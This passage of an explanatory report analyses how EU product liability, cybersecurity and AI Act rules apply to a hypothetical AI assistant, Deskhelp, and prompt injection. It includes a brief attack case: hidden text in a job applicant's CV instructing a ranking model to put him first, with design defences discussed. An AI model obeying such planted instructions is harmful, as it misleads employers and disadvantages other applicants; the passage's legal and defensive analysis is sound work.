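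Many AI products are cloud services, and some fall outside the act. Springlex's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* reproduces the definition of a product with digital elements, which includes "its remote data processing solutions". These are services that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs for at least one of its functions. Deskhelp's hosted model qualifies because the vendor built it for the app and the app needs it.

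A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally outside the act. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates how many cloud providers manage security risk as organisations, but it does not set default settings for each product. If a small developer's desktop app calls another company's general-purpose model, that model service is probably outside the act too, because the developer did not design it. The developer still has to secure the app. Two assistants with the same model and weakness could therefore be subject to different duties because one is an app and the other is a web page.

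The security act could also help the student win compensation under the directive. If she shows that Deskhelp broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of loss, the court must presume that the product was defective. The act's requirements on secure defaults and on protecting data from unauthorised changes seem likely to qualify.

### Warnings under the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. An ordinary file organiser is not classed as high-risk. Authorities began enforcing the act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The transparency rules include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which would not have helped either of Deskhelp's victims.

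The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start the same day. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, were due a year later, on 2 August 2027. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

Suppose that Deskhelp's vendor starts selling it to employers for ranking job applicants. It is now high-risk, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to rank him first. Under Article 9, the vendor has to deal with the danger in order:

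1. Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. The vendor could strip invisible text before the model reads a CV.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks it cannot eliminate. It could have a recruiter check the ranking against the original CVs.
3. Give employers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

A warning is the third step, so a vendor that skips the first two has not complied. The order resembles the American principle that a warning does not replace a reasonable design, but European law requires the vendor to follow the order before the product goes on sale. The "technically feasible" standard also requires more than a general statement that prompt injection is unsolved, since some defences, such as stripping invisible text from a CV, are easy.

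Under Article 13, the vendor's instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested, along with known circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and how people should supervise the system. Deskhelp's page tells employers that an attack is possible, but they would also need to know how well the system withstood attacks in tests. The instructions go to the employer, so the applicants whom the hidden text pushes down the ranking may never see them.

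Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article does not name prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which fits the CV well. The vendor has to achieve an appropriate level of security but does not have to make the system immune to attack. If the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the vendor documents this properly, it generally also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

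A vendor's documentation can affect which duties apply, because a product's intended purpose depends partly on its instructions and sales material. If Deskhelp's vendor describes it only as a file organiser but an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties. However, a vendor cannot safely rely on a small-print disclaimer if its advertisements show recruiters using the product.

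The help page has these effects under the three laws:

| Law | What the warning can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Inform what users can expect, and support a claim that a user was careless | Make unsafe defaults safe, or support a cap on compensation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Meet part of the duty to inform users | Replace secure defaults, fixes or reports of attacks |
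| AI Act, for organising files | Help show that the vendor did not intend a high-risk use | Protect the vendor if its advertising promotes such a use |
| AI Act, for ranking applicants | Form part of the instructions for employers | Excuse the vendor from removing and controlling risks first |

### Objections over cost and uncertainty

Businesses object that they cannot predict how courts will apply the new liability rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business coalition, wants guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation, and that business leaders fear more lawsuits and different rules in different countries. The fear of different rules has some basis, since Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding test for when proof is too difficult, although the directive does not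 clearly allow this. Nobody yet knows what level of resistance to prompt injection the public is "entitled to expect", and the answer may change each time the models improve.

A vendor can reduce that uncertainty by choosing cautious defaults, since a court is less likely to find a defect in a product that asks before deleting files. Such defaults make the product somewhat less convenient and do not settle every case, but uncertainty about the exact standard is a poor reason to leave a known attack route open.

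Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. In 2022, the European Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost manufacturers up to about €29 billion in total, around 2% of the turnover of the industries affected. It also estimated that companies would save €180–290 billion a year by having fewer security incidents. But the Commission was promoting its own proposal, and the average is a poor guide to what a firm with one employee would pay.

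Januschewsky is in roughly that position. He builds his own tools with Claude Code and planned to start testing an email app with outside users in December 2026. He argues that the Product Liability Directive matters more than the AI Act for small software firms. A developer who offers such an app commercially is its manufacturer even if a model wrote most of the code. The directive gives small software makers one concession. A company that builds their software into its own product can agree not to pass the cost of a defect back to them. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, and Germany's government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allowed such agreements.

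Some politicians think the law still demands too little. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI product. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member rejected the idea that liability holds back innovation.
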